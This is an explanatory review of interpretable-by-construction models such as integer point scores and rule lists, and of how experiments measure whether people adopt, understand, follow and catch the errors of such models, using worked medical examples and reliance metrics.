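# Do people use and check interpretable-by-construction models?

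## Transparent models and the claim that people can check them

An interpretable-by-construction model, or transparent model for short, is a predictive model whose whole calculation is simple enough for a person to read and follow. Its opposite is a black box, whose calculation the user cannot see or follow. A familiar kind of transparent model is the integer-point score, which adds small whole-number points for each factor present and turns the total into a risk or a recommendation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, traces such scores to 1928, when the criminologist Ernest Burgess published one for predicting which prisoners would violate parole. It gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Physicians have since developed hundreds of scores.

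Researchers often recommend transparent models for decisions about bail or medical treatment, partly on statistical grounds and partly because the person deciding can supposedly understand the model, use it well and notice when it is wrong. Anyone reading Burgess's score could see that it gave immigrants extra points, but they might not have considered that a fault.

### One model in several forms

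A hypothetical model has three yes-or-no factors. Factor A scores 2 points, B and C score 1 point each, and a total of 2 or more triggers an action, such as calling a specialist. The same model can be written in other forms that give the same decisions.

| Form | The whole model |
|---|---|
| Integer-point score | A = 2, B = 1, C = 1; act at 2 or more |
| Rule | Act if A, or both B and C |
| Rule list | If A, act. Otherwise, if B and C, act. Otherwise, do not act. |

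A patient with B and C but not A scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the doctor calls the specialist. The rule gives the same answer because its second half holds. The rule list takes its answer from the first line that applies, which for this patient is the line about B and C, so the doctor again calls. A patient with C alone scores 1, neither half of the rule holds, and only the last line of the rule list applies, so the doctor does not call under any of the three models.

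The score and the rule agree on all eight combinations of the three yes-or-no factors, with five leading to action and three not. But the score also separates patients whom the rule treats alike, such as one with all three factors, who scores 4, and one with A alone, who scores 2. Real scores use these extra steps. Misirlioglu, Yarsilikal Guleroglu and Cetin (2026), in *PAD Score*, sorted women with a detached placenta by their risk of a dangerous clotting disorder, which developed in 2.9 per cent of those with 0 to 4 points, 7.6 per cent of those with 5 to 8, and 86 per cent of those with 9 or more.

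Experts wrote the early models by hand, but an algorithm can now pick the factors and the cut-offs. Rudin reproduces a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for a man aged 18 to 20; otherwise, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; otherwise, for anyone with more than three priors; and otherwise it predicts no arrest. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

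share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

A linear model is a weighted sum of factors, with the weights visible, and a sparse one uses only a few factors. The A-B-C score is an example. Its total is 2A + B + C, where each letter is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent. The weights need not be whole numbers, and rounding them can change a decision. With weights of 1.8, 1.1 and 0.9, a patient with A alone would total 1.8 and fall short of the threshold, but the rounded score of 2 leads to a call. Finding the best few factors is hard even for a computer. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that p candidate factors have 2^p subsets, or more than a million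 for 20 factors.

A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per factor where a linear model has one weight per factor:

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each x is a factor, and each f is a curve that the algorithm learns from data. If factor A were old age, the point score would add 2 points above some cut-off and nothing below it, whereas a GAM could let the risk rise slowly until 60 and steeply afterwards. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on predicting survival times, counts both as "glass-box" models because a set of simple plots describes them completely. Some GAMs have plots that are easier to read than others. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, ties readability to having few curves that are smooth. In *InterpretML* (2019), Nori, Jenkins and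 colleagues released a free Microsoft software package containing a modern GAM, the Explainable Boosting Machine, which they reported can be as accurate as many black boxes.

### Explanations added to a black box

A model may be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a risk tool widely used for bail and parole decisions in the United States, is secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could follow the model if the company published it.

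Developers who want to keep a black box can add a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. SHAP, a popular method of this kind, credits each factor with a share of the output. Such an explanation can disagree with the model. Suppose a company hides the A-B-C model, and an explanation method summarizes it as "acts when A is present". This summary matches the model on seven of the eight combinations. It fails on the patient from the first worked case, who has B and C but not A, because the model triggers a call that the explanation doesn't account for. With a transparent model, the doctor reads the calculation itself, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong.

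### The case for transparent models

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the black box would itself be the model, and the black box would be unnecessary. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases and the user cannot tell which ones, Rudin sees no reason to trust either the explanation or the black box.

Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes must predict better, which is the usual objection to transparent models. Rudin's argument applies above all to structured data, meaning tables of meaningful factors such as age or number of arrests. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and repairing the data. On the Broward County data, the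 three-rule list above has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Rudin expects such results because limited data usually leave many different models about equally accurate, a group that researchers call the Rashomon set, and a large enough group probably contains a simple model. The existence of that simple model is a conjecture, and Rudin concedes that finding it can take heavy computation and expert time.

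In newer results, interpretable models lose little or no accuracy compared with black boxes. These results measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* (Dueñas-Ruiz, Manzano Nieves and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm to relearn the cut-offs and points of an intensive-care score that experts had set by consensus in 1996. On 14,848 admissions, the AUC for predicting death rose from 0.751 to 0.811, against 0.818 for XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees. The new score is still a sum of points, but it runs from 0 to 71 and comes with a calculator, because few doctors will add it up in their heads.

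Kotter, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score*, rounded a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, into a score made of whole points. When each version caught 90 per cent of the hours that preceded sepsis, 5.1 per cent of its alarms were correct. This is weaker support than the title suggests, because both versions were simple models and neither did much better than chance at that threshold. The team had set the share of hours preceding sepsis in the test data at 5 per cent.

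*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses the accuracy gap to argue against Rudin. Its black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and its GAM 0.900, while a predictor rebuilt from SHAP explanations alone reached 0.895. On those figures, a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what the GAM would have shown. This is a fair reply about accuracy, but it does not answer the point about single cases, because a set of explanations can carry most of the information in a dataset and still be wrong about an individual patient.

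Part of Rudin's argument is about the people who use the models. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. With a transparent model, they could see the omission and allow for it. Typing errors are also likely on long forms. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Rudin therefore suggests a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate transparent model exists. A milder version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are.

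Medical researchers also link interpretability to adoption. Nigam, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning in the assessment and management of acute gastrointestinal bleeding*, write that clinicians prefer models they understand. They call this key to the wide use of scorecards such as the Glasgow-Blatchford score for bleeding, even where the scores' performance is less than excellent. Kotter and colleagues blame the low use of machine learning for sepsis partly on poor interpretability. Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues describe lack of transparency as a major barrier to trust and real-world adoption.

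None of these three papers measured adoption. Nigam and colleagues wrote a narrative review, and the other two teams tested predictions on stored hospital records, with no clinician using the score. The old scores differ from machine learning in more than readability, since clinicians already know them and many of the scores need no new software. Kotter and colleagues list installation, regulation and the difficulty of changing clinicians' habits among the obstacles to adoption. The popularity of point scores is therefore equally consistent with doctors wanting to understand their tools and with doctors continuing to use what they learned in training.

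Vidal and Ferry report the advocates' view that transparency by design makes errors easier to detect, and quote a later line from Rudin and co-authors, "understandable models have understandable flaws." The quote doesn't specify who can understand the models or their flaws. A data scientist with a week and the full dataset may well find a flaw that a nurse with one patient and two minutes will not.

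### Four separate claims

The case for transparent models therefore contains at least four claims about people, and each needs its own evidence:

1. People will adopt the model. When a suitable patient arrives, the doctor actually works out the A-B-C score.
2. People will understand it. Told that a patient has B and C, the doctor can say what the model will recommend before seeing the output.
3. People will follow it when it is right. A doctor who was about to send that patient home calls the specialist.
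4. People will catch it when it is wrong. The doctor notices that someone ticked B by mistake, or that this patient has a danger the model leaves out, or that the points themselves no longer fit the hospital's patients.

A model can satisfy one of these and fail another. Every doctor on a ward may know the A-B-C rule by heart but never apply it. If the hospital's computer calculates the score and places the call automatically, the rule is fully used even if nobody understands it.

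Trying to catch a model's bad advice can also lead people to reject its good advice. Suppose the model gives the right yes-or-no answer for 90 patients in 100. A doctor who always follows it gets 90 right and catches none of the ten errors. A doctor who overrides it for 20 patients picked at random will, on average, correct two errors and spoil 18 good answers, which leaves 74 right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding helps only when more than half of the overridden answers are wrong. Understanding the formula might help a doctor spot the errors, or it might make the formula so persuasive that the doctor stops looking at the patient.

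In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues studied 3,800 laypeople who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw the model's short formula were better at predicting its output, but they followed it no more closely when doing so would have helped. In some of the experiments, seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge in a later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that such experiments have had "sometimes nonintuitive results".

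The distinction matters legally because rules that require human oversight depend on people catching errors. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a research framework, effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work, and a readable formula doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

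## Deciding what counts as use and as checking

If a hospital installs the A-B-C score and later reports that its doctors "use" it, the hospital may mean that the score appears on their screens, that they look at it, or that it changes patients' treatment. These are successive steps, and a model can fail at any of them.

| Step | Measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Share of eligible cases in which the decision-maker could get the score | Whether anyone looks at it |
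| Consulted | Uptake: share of eligible cases in which someone works out or opens the score | Whether that person took any notice |
| Considered | Share of consulted cases in which the person can report the score or gives a reason for following or rejecting it | Influence that people are unaware of, and reasons they write only to complete a form |
| Decision changed | Difference between first and final decisions, or between decisions with and without the model | Whether the change was an improvement |
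| Outcome changed | Difference in what happens to patients or defendants with and without the model | Which earlier step failed, if there is no difference |

Suppose 1,000 eligible patients arrive, and the score is available for 900 of them. Doctors consult it for 300, consider it for 200 and change their decision because of it for 20. They have changed their decision for one in ten of the patients for whom they considered the score, but for only one in fifty of all eligible patients.

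Laboratory experiments usually produce the more favourable kind of figure, because participants have the model's output in front of them. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume that the person consults the recommendation before deciding. This assumption may be false on a ward, as it was for a heart disease instrument that doctors had but seldom consulted. If the hospital's computer displays the score automatically, recorded uptake rises to 100 per cent and no longer shows whether doctors consult the score.

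### Influence on a numerical estimate

When the output is a number, such as a price or a risk, three measures are common. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used all of them in their apartment-price experiments:

simulation error = |model's output − person's guess of that output|

deviation = |model's output − person's final estimate|

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's output − first estimate|

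Simulation error is a measure of understanding, and misses whether people then follow the output or ignore it.

Deviation measures how far a person's final estimate is from the model's, but not how much the person moved to get there. Suppose someone first values an apartment at 800,000 dollars, sees the model's estimate of 1,200,000 and settles on 1,000,000. The deviation is 200,000, the same as for someone who thought 1,000,000 from the start and never moved. Weight of advice distinguishes the two people. It is 200,000 / 400,000 = 0.5 for the one who moved halfway to the model's estimate, and 0 for the one who didn't move.

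Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's output, because the denominator is zero. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left such cases out, so their averages describe only cases where the person and the model initially differed. When the two differ only slightly, a trivial revision can produce a huge value. The formula also doesn't distinguish moving towards the advice from moving away from it. A person who drops from 800,000 to 600,000 after seeing the model's 1,200,000 still scores 0.5. Moving halfway towards the model's estimate also scores 0.5, whether that estimate is good or bad.

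The timing of the first estimate matters too. In a pilot, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for a first estimate of each apartment just before showing the model's prediction. Participants who saw the short formula gave first estimates closer to the predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the weights from earlier apartments. The team therefore collected every first estimate before introducing the model.

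Asking people for an independent judgement first fixes the measurement but changes the task. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions involve no such judgement, and that people may cling to their first guess. A doctor who must commit to an opinion may also examine the patient more carefully. Results from these experiments apply best to workplaces where people must also give a first opinion.

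### Why agreement is a poor measure of checking

For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the model's output. The table shows four hypothetical users who each make 100 decisions with a model whose output is right for 80 of them. Overriding a wrong output always gives the right decision because there are only two options.

| User | Correct outputs followed (of 80) | Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | Agreement | Right decisions | Gap between the two rates |
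|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots every error | 80 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 80% | 100 | 100 points |
| Spots some errors | 70 (87.5%) | 10 (50%) | 80% | 80 | 37.5 points |
| Overrides at random | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 80% | 68 | 0 points |
| Follows everything | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 100% | 80 | 0 points |

Three of the users have the same agreement rate, though one of them catches every error and another cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. Accuracy does not distinguish all the users either. The user who spots some errors makes 80 right decisions, as many as the user who never checks, because the first user rejects as many correct outputs as wrong ones. The users do differ in the gap between how often they follow correct outputs and how often they follow wrong ones.

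Accuracy can be a misleading measure of checking, because it can rise when people simply agree more often with a model that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each. Accuracy was 61.8 per cent in the first group and 66.9 per cent in the second. The second group followed correct advice more often (77.4 per cent against 67.8), but it also followed wrong advice more often (64.6 per cent against 56.2). The gap between these two rates was 12.8 points in the second group and 11.6 in the first, so the second group was hardly better at telling correct advice from wrong. People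 who agreed with the AI every time would have been right in 75 per cent of cases, more often than either group.

Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong and the person could have known better. Experimenters usually measure it as the share of wrong outputs that people follow, which leaves out the correct outputs that people reject. Kokje et al. (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. Someone tracking only overreliance would have counted this as better checking.

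The gap has a weakness too, which appears once the person's first answers are known. Suppose a doctor judges 100 patients before seeing the model. Both are right about 60 patients and both are wrong about 10. For 20 patients only the model is right, and for another 10 only the doctor is. Two ratios describe what happens next, in the form given by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*:

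relative AI reliance = switches to a correct output / cases where only the model was right

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / cases where only the person was right

Say the doctor switches to the model's answer for 12 of the 20 patients where only the model was right, and for 6 of the 10 where only the doctor was right. Relative AI reliance is 12/20 = 0.6 and relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.4. The doctor switched 60 per cent of the time whether or not the model was right, so the doctor was not checking the advice at all. Yet the doctor followed 72 of the 80 correct outputs (90 per cent) and 16 of the 20 wrong ones (80 per cent), a gap of 10 points. That gap comes from the doctor's own medical knowledge, because the doctor's first answer matched the model's more often when the model was right.

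These ratios in turn leave out the ten patients about whom both the doctor and the model were wrong. Those ten are half of the model's errors, and perhaps the more dangerous half, because nothing prompts the doctor to look again. A study that collects first answers should therefore report both the ratios and the overall rates.

Guo and colleagues also calculate the best result anyone could have achieved with the available information. Suppose that 12 of the 30 patients on whom the doctor and the model disagree have an unusual test result. The doctor is right about 8 of those 12, and the model is right about 16 of the other 18. The best policy is to trust the doctor when the result is unusual and the model otherwise, which gives 60 + 8 + 16 = 84 right decisions. The doctor in the example followed the model in 18 disagreements, as the best policy does, but not the same 18, and made only 76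 right decisions. Guo and colleagues call the missing 8 a discrimination loss. A doctor who always followed the model would make 80 right decisions, and the missing 4 would be a reliance loss, the loss from following the model too often or too seldom. Separating the two losses is useful because they have different remedies. Telling doctors how accurate the model is may correct how often they follow it, but to know when to follow it they also need to learn what the unusual test result means.

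### Wrong inputs, wrong outputs and faulty models

So far "wrong" has meant a wrong output. A person checking a transparent model might also look for a wrong input or for faults in the model's points, and each kind of error needs its own measure.

For wrong inputs, the natural measure of checking is the share of incorrect entries that people correct. Counting overrides would miss many of these corrections, because a wrong entry doesn't always change the recommendation. If a patient has factor A, the A-B-C score is already 2, so mistakenly ticking B doesn't change the decision to call a specialist. The mistake would matter if the hospital used the total to rank patients. Counting overrides can also give people too much credit for checking, as when a doctor rejects the output on a hunch but leaves the mistaken tick in the record.

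When the entries are correct but the output is wrong, the measures are the gap and the two ratios above. These do not show why a user overrode an output, so a study should also ask for the reason.

Experimenters can test whether people notice a faulty model by recording whether users report the fault, how many cases they see before reporting it, and how often they report a fault in a sound model. One wrong output is poor evidence of a fault, since even a sound model is sometimes wrong. Individual overrides are also a poor measure, because a doctor may correct the score for every elderly patient for a year without reporting the fault, and the next doctor will then be using the same faulty score.

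### Why trust scores are a poor substitute

Asking people whether they trust a model is much easier than finding out whether they follow it at the right times. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance by behaviour and argue that trust ratings cannot replace such measures. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it but have to rely on it anyway. Trust is also an attitude to the system as a whole, whereas checking requires treating some outputs differently from others. Raees and Papangelis also criticise rates of agreement and switching because they ignore whether the advice was correct.

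Reported trust is an imperfect guide to whether people rely on an AI or check its claims. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust scores correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's advice, accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported lower trust. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A deployment team that aimed for high trust scores could therefore discourage the checking it wanted. Interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found students who expressed little trust in AI but relied on it heavily.

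People's accounts of their own behaviour are not much better. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) showed AI predictions to 200 people. Only 16 said they had relied mainly on the AI, and 80 described working from the data without mentioning the AI. Yet their accuracy rose and fell with the accuracy of the predictions they saw.

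*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, reports that a short trust scale predicted people's intention to rely on a system. Trust ratings may therefore help a hospital guess whether staff will adopt a score, but the review concludes that they cannot establish good judgement on their own.

Behavioural measures also need care, because researchers have not agreed on definitions. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten measure reliance from the advice and the final decision, and another ten also use the person's first answer. The review's main text defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice, but its appendix counts only correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements. The doctor with 100 patients followed 16 of 20 wrong outputs, which is an overreliance rate of 80 per cent by the first definition, and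 abandoned 6 correct answers in 30 disagreements, which is 20 per cent by the second. The appendix also inverts the formula for weight of advice, which would turn the 0.5 in the apartment example into 2. Anyone comparing published rates should first check the formulas behind them.

Of the 22 experiments, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers. The measures can also be applied to nurses or judges, but the typical values from these experiments may not carry over to them.

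### Three groups, one set of predictions

Measuring behaviour correctly still leaves the problem of what caused it. To find out whether a visible calculation helps, an experiment needs three groups who judge the same cases:

1. People with no model.
2. People who see the model's output alone.
3. People who see the output and the model itself.

Suppose people make the right decision 60 per cent of the time without a model, 70 per cent when they see only its output, and 71 per cent when they can also see how it works. The advice raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and the transparency by 1. Without the output-only group, the experimenters would see a rise from 60 to 71 per cent and might credit all of it to transparency.

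Alufaisan and colleagues divided 300 people into three groups, which received no AI help, AI predictions, or AI predictions with explanations. On the task of guessing people's incomes, both groups with AI were more accurate than the group without, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Alufaisan and colleagues note that, without the predictions-only group, it would have been reasonable but wrong to infer that explanations had improved decisions.

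Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found the same pattern in combined results from 27 articles. People who received AI advice with explanations did better on average than people with no support, but explanations added little to AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The analysis covers explanations of AI outputs in general, so it does not settle what a fully readable model would add, but it shows that much of an apparent benefit can come from the advice.

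Both groups that see predictions must see the same ones. If the readable model is less accurate, or errs on different cases, the comparison mixes the effect of reading the model with the effect of its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built a two-factor and an eight-factor formula, rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000, and chose ordinary test apartments on which the rounded predictions matched.

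The group with no model also shows whether people could have judged the cases correctly on their own. If 70 per cent of unaided people judge a set of cases correctly, and only 45 per cent do so after seeing a wrong output, the output has misled many who would otherwise have been right. If unaided people do no better than chance, following the wrong output is hardly a failure of checking. Scoring the model alone is also useful, because people's accuracy can then be compared with the model's. In the study by Alufaisan and colleagues, only 14 of the 200 people who saw the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI.

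### Planted errors and the number of judgements

A good model makes few errors, and in daily work people may never learn which outputs were wrong. Experimenters therefore plant errors by including cases whose output they know to be wrong. Mishra and colleagues chose three cars with correct advice for every car with wrong advice. They kept that ratio whether or not the photographs and specifications pointed the same way, so agreement between the two didn't indicate whether the advice was correct.

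A planted error has to match the kind of checking being tested. The experimenter might mistype an age to test whether people catch wrong inputs, or include a patient with a danger that the score omits to test whether they catch wrong outputs. Testing whether people notice a faulty model requires changing the points the model assigns and running enough cases for the harm to become visible. In a working hospital, someone must also be ready to intercept the planted error before it affects a patient.

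The order of cases in an experiment matters because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it fail, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put their unusual apartments last. The frequency of errors probably matters too. Participants who see a wrong output in every fourth case may stay more alert than a nurse who sees one a month, so a high detection rate in an experiment may overstate how often nurses catch errors on the ward.

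Experiments on checking also need more data than they seem to. Suppose that people follow 60 per cent of wrong outputs when they see the output alone, and the experimenters hope that showing the model will cut this to 50 per cent. The usual approximation for the number of judgements needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that does not exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 judgements per group. Only judgements of wrong outputs count. If the model errs in 20 per cent of cases, each group must make 1,925 decisions to yield 385 useful ones.

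The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but ten judgements by one credulous person contain less information than ten by different people. A common correction multiplies n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of wrong outputs each person judges and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements. With k at 10 and ρ at 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and each group needs about 732 judgements from 74 people. The analysis should also allow for this correlation, usually with a mixed-effects model, which estimates differences between people as well as between groups.

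Results can vary even more between cases than between people. Mishra and colleagues found large differences between cars and, after accounting for these, almost no variation between participants. An experiment with two planted errors can therefore mislead no matter how many people take part, because the result may depend on those two cases.

Their study had 60 people per group and 16 cars per person, enough to detect a difference of about 6 points in overall accuracy between two groups. But each group made only 240 judgements of wrong advice. By the formula above, even if these were all independent, the study would need a difference of about 13 points in following wrong advice to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. An experiment of this size that found no significant change in error detection could easily have missed a real change of ten points.

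## Choosing a form that people can read

A hospital could print the A-B-C model on a pocket card as a point score or as a rule, and both cards would always give the same recommendation. Doctors might still read one card faster, remember it better or follow it more often. To find out, experimenters give people a model and set them small tasks. In simulation, people work out the model's answer for a case. In verification, they check whether a proposed answer agrees with the model. In a counterfactual task, they say whether changing one factor would change the answer, or look for a change that would. For example, a doctor might ask whether a patient would still need a specialist if one test had come back normal.

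These tasks test whether people understand a model, not whether they catch its mistakes. They are still a sensible place to start, because someone who cannot follow a model is unlikely to find the step where it goes wrong.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. Each rule in a decision set can be read on its own, whereas a reader who jumps to line four of a rule list must still rule out lines one to three. In an earlier experiment that Lage and colleagues cite, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec found that people described parts of a decision set faster and more accurately than parts of a rule list.

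The 2019 experiments used rules about invented aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In the clinical version, the rules matched an alien's symptoms to drugs, and in the recipe version they matched settings, such as the weekend, to foods. The team recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already handle rules of this kind.

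The table shows how many seconds each change to the model added to the time people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the decision set | Clinical version | Recipe version |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out inside the rules, not defined separately | −13.0 | −7.9 |
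| One more repetition of the relevant factors | +1.9 | +0.9 |

An intermediate concept is a combination of factors that the rules treat as a unit. For example, a hospital's rules might use "unstable" to mean a low blood pressure or a fast pulse. Intermediate concepts had statistically significant effects in both versions, while repetition had no significant effect in either. The paper's text and its table of p-values are inconsistent about which version showed a significant effect for the number of rules and terms. The p-values point to the clinical version.

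By these figures, one new concept slows a reader about as much as five or six extra rules. A developer who measures simplicity by counting rules would miss most of that slowdown. People were also slower when the concept was defined once in a separate box than when it was spelled out wherever it occurred, although Lage and colleagues had expected the box to help. The separate definition may have made the rules harder to scan. But these concepts were new to the participants, and a doctor who regularly uses the word "shock" may not need to look up its definition.

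No kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. People had been told to put accuracy before speed, so they probably took longer on harder models instead of making more mistakes. People on a busy ward may not have that extra time. In the team's pilot studies, people under time pressure preferred guessing to leaving a question unanswered. Throughout, people took about 9 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and got more of them wrong.

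Research on model length is less consistent. In the apartment-price experiments, people simulated a two-factor formula better than an eight-factor one, but Lage and colleagues cite studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand. A very short model can leave out a step that readers need to understand the others.

### Rules compared with weights

Earlier comparisons of rules with weighted sums also disagree. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) lists one study in which rules helped people predict a model's output and another in which weights helped more. A third, with a large sample, found decision trees easier to interpret on individual cases than logistic regression. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether a wine's alcohol content is above 11 per cent, and each path through it is an if-then rule.

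Rawshan and colleagues then ran their own comparison with 340 people recruited online, after turning away another 300 who failed a comprehension test. Participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six measurements. Some had a decision tree to help them, some had a list of weights, and some had a random mixture of the two. The tree or weights stayed on the screen in some trials, and participants had to remember them in the rest.

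The tree and the weights were simplified approximations of the network, and agreed with it in 90 per cent of the test cases. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would therefore have scored 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With a transparent model, the tree would be the model itself, so following it perfectly would score 100 per cent.

Neither the tree nor the weights worked better for both datasets. For mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted 78.7 per cent of outputs correctly, against 65.6 per cent for people who could see the weights. For wines, people working from memory did better with the weights, at 72.3 per cent against 63.9 per cent with the tree. The relationships in the wine data were closer to linear, which suits weights, and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree.

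Hiding the tree, so that people had to work from memory, lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points for mushrooms and 11 for wines, but hiding the weights made no significant difference. Think-aloud interviews with 24 students suggest why. Many students who had seen weights remembered only the direction and rough size of each measurement's effect. Students who had seen a tree needed to remember the right measurement and cut-off at every branch. One compared a value with 0.56 when the correct cut-off was 0.72. This result applies mainly to rules with numerical cut-offs, because a rule made of yes-or-no factors has none to forget.

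Even with the tree in front of them, people scored 11 to 15 percentage points below the 90 per cent that the tree would have scored, although the larger trees were only three questions deep. Some students who were given weights tried to multiply each weight by its measurement and add up the results, but others judged by eye, and one said that "the exact math involved is too complicated for me". A developer should not assume that people who can see a formula will calculate it. With point scores, readers don't have to multiply, because each factor is either present or absent.

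The counterfactual task was much harder. People had to change one measurement of a wine so that the network's answer flipped, and they succeeded in 43.6 per cent of trials with weights and 26.8 per cent with the tree. For mushrooms the two forms did not differ significantly. The poor result for the tree is weak evidence against trees as models. The tree was a stand-in for the network, and some attempts failed because the change crossed the tree's cut-off but not the network's. Rawshan and colleagues fitted a computer simulation of human memory and reasoning to the answers. They used it to estimate that in about 43 per cent of the counterfactual trials with trees, people repeated a change they had made before, a quick strategy that seldom worked.

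### Why log-odds weights are hard to use

Many medical and financial models are logistic regressions. Their weights do not add to the probability that the model predicts. They add to the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Adding one unit to a factor with weight β therefore multiplies the odds by e^β. To find the new probability, a reader must convert the starting probability to odds, multiply, and convert back. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué et al., 2024) gives the example of a factor with a weight of 1.61, which multiplies the odds by 5. The first two rows below come from that paper, and the third applies the same weight to someone already at high risk.

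| Risk before | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.556 | 35.7% | 25.7 points |
| 25% | 0.333 | 1.667 | 62.5% | 37.5 points |
| 90% | 9 | 45 | 97.8% | 7.8 points |

One published weight thus has a different effect on each person, which readers can't see from the number 1.61. If the lender or hospital treats a risk of 50 per cent or more as high, an extra unit moves the person in the second row into the high-risk group but leaves the person in the first row outside it.

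To test whether this troubles skilled readers, Dervovic and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan and analysed the answers of 36. Each scenario showed the coefficients of two small models with two inputs, along with both models' outputs for one case. Participants then predicted how each output would move when one input changed. One model was a logistic regression. The other was a straight-line version of it:

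risk = 1/2 + (β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …) / 5.2, with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those values

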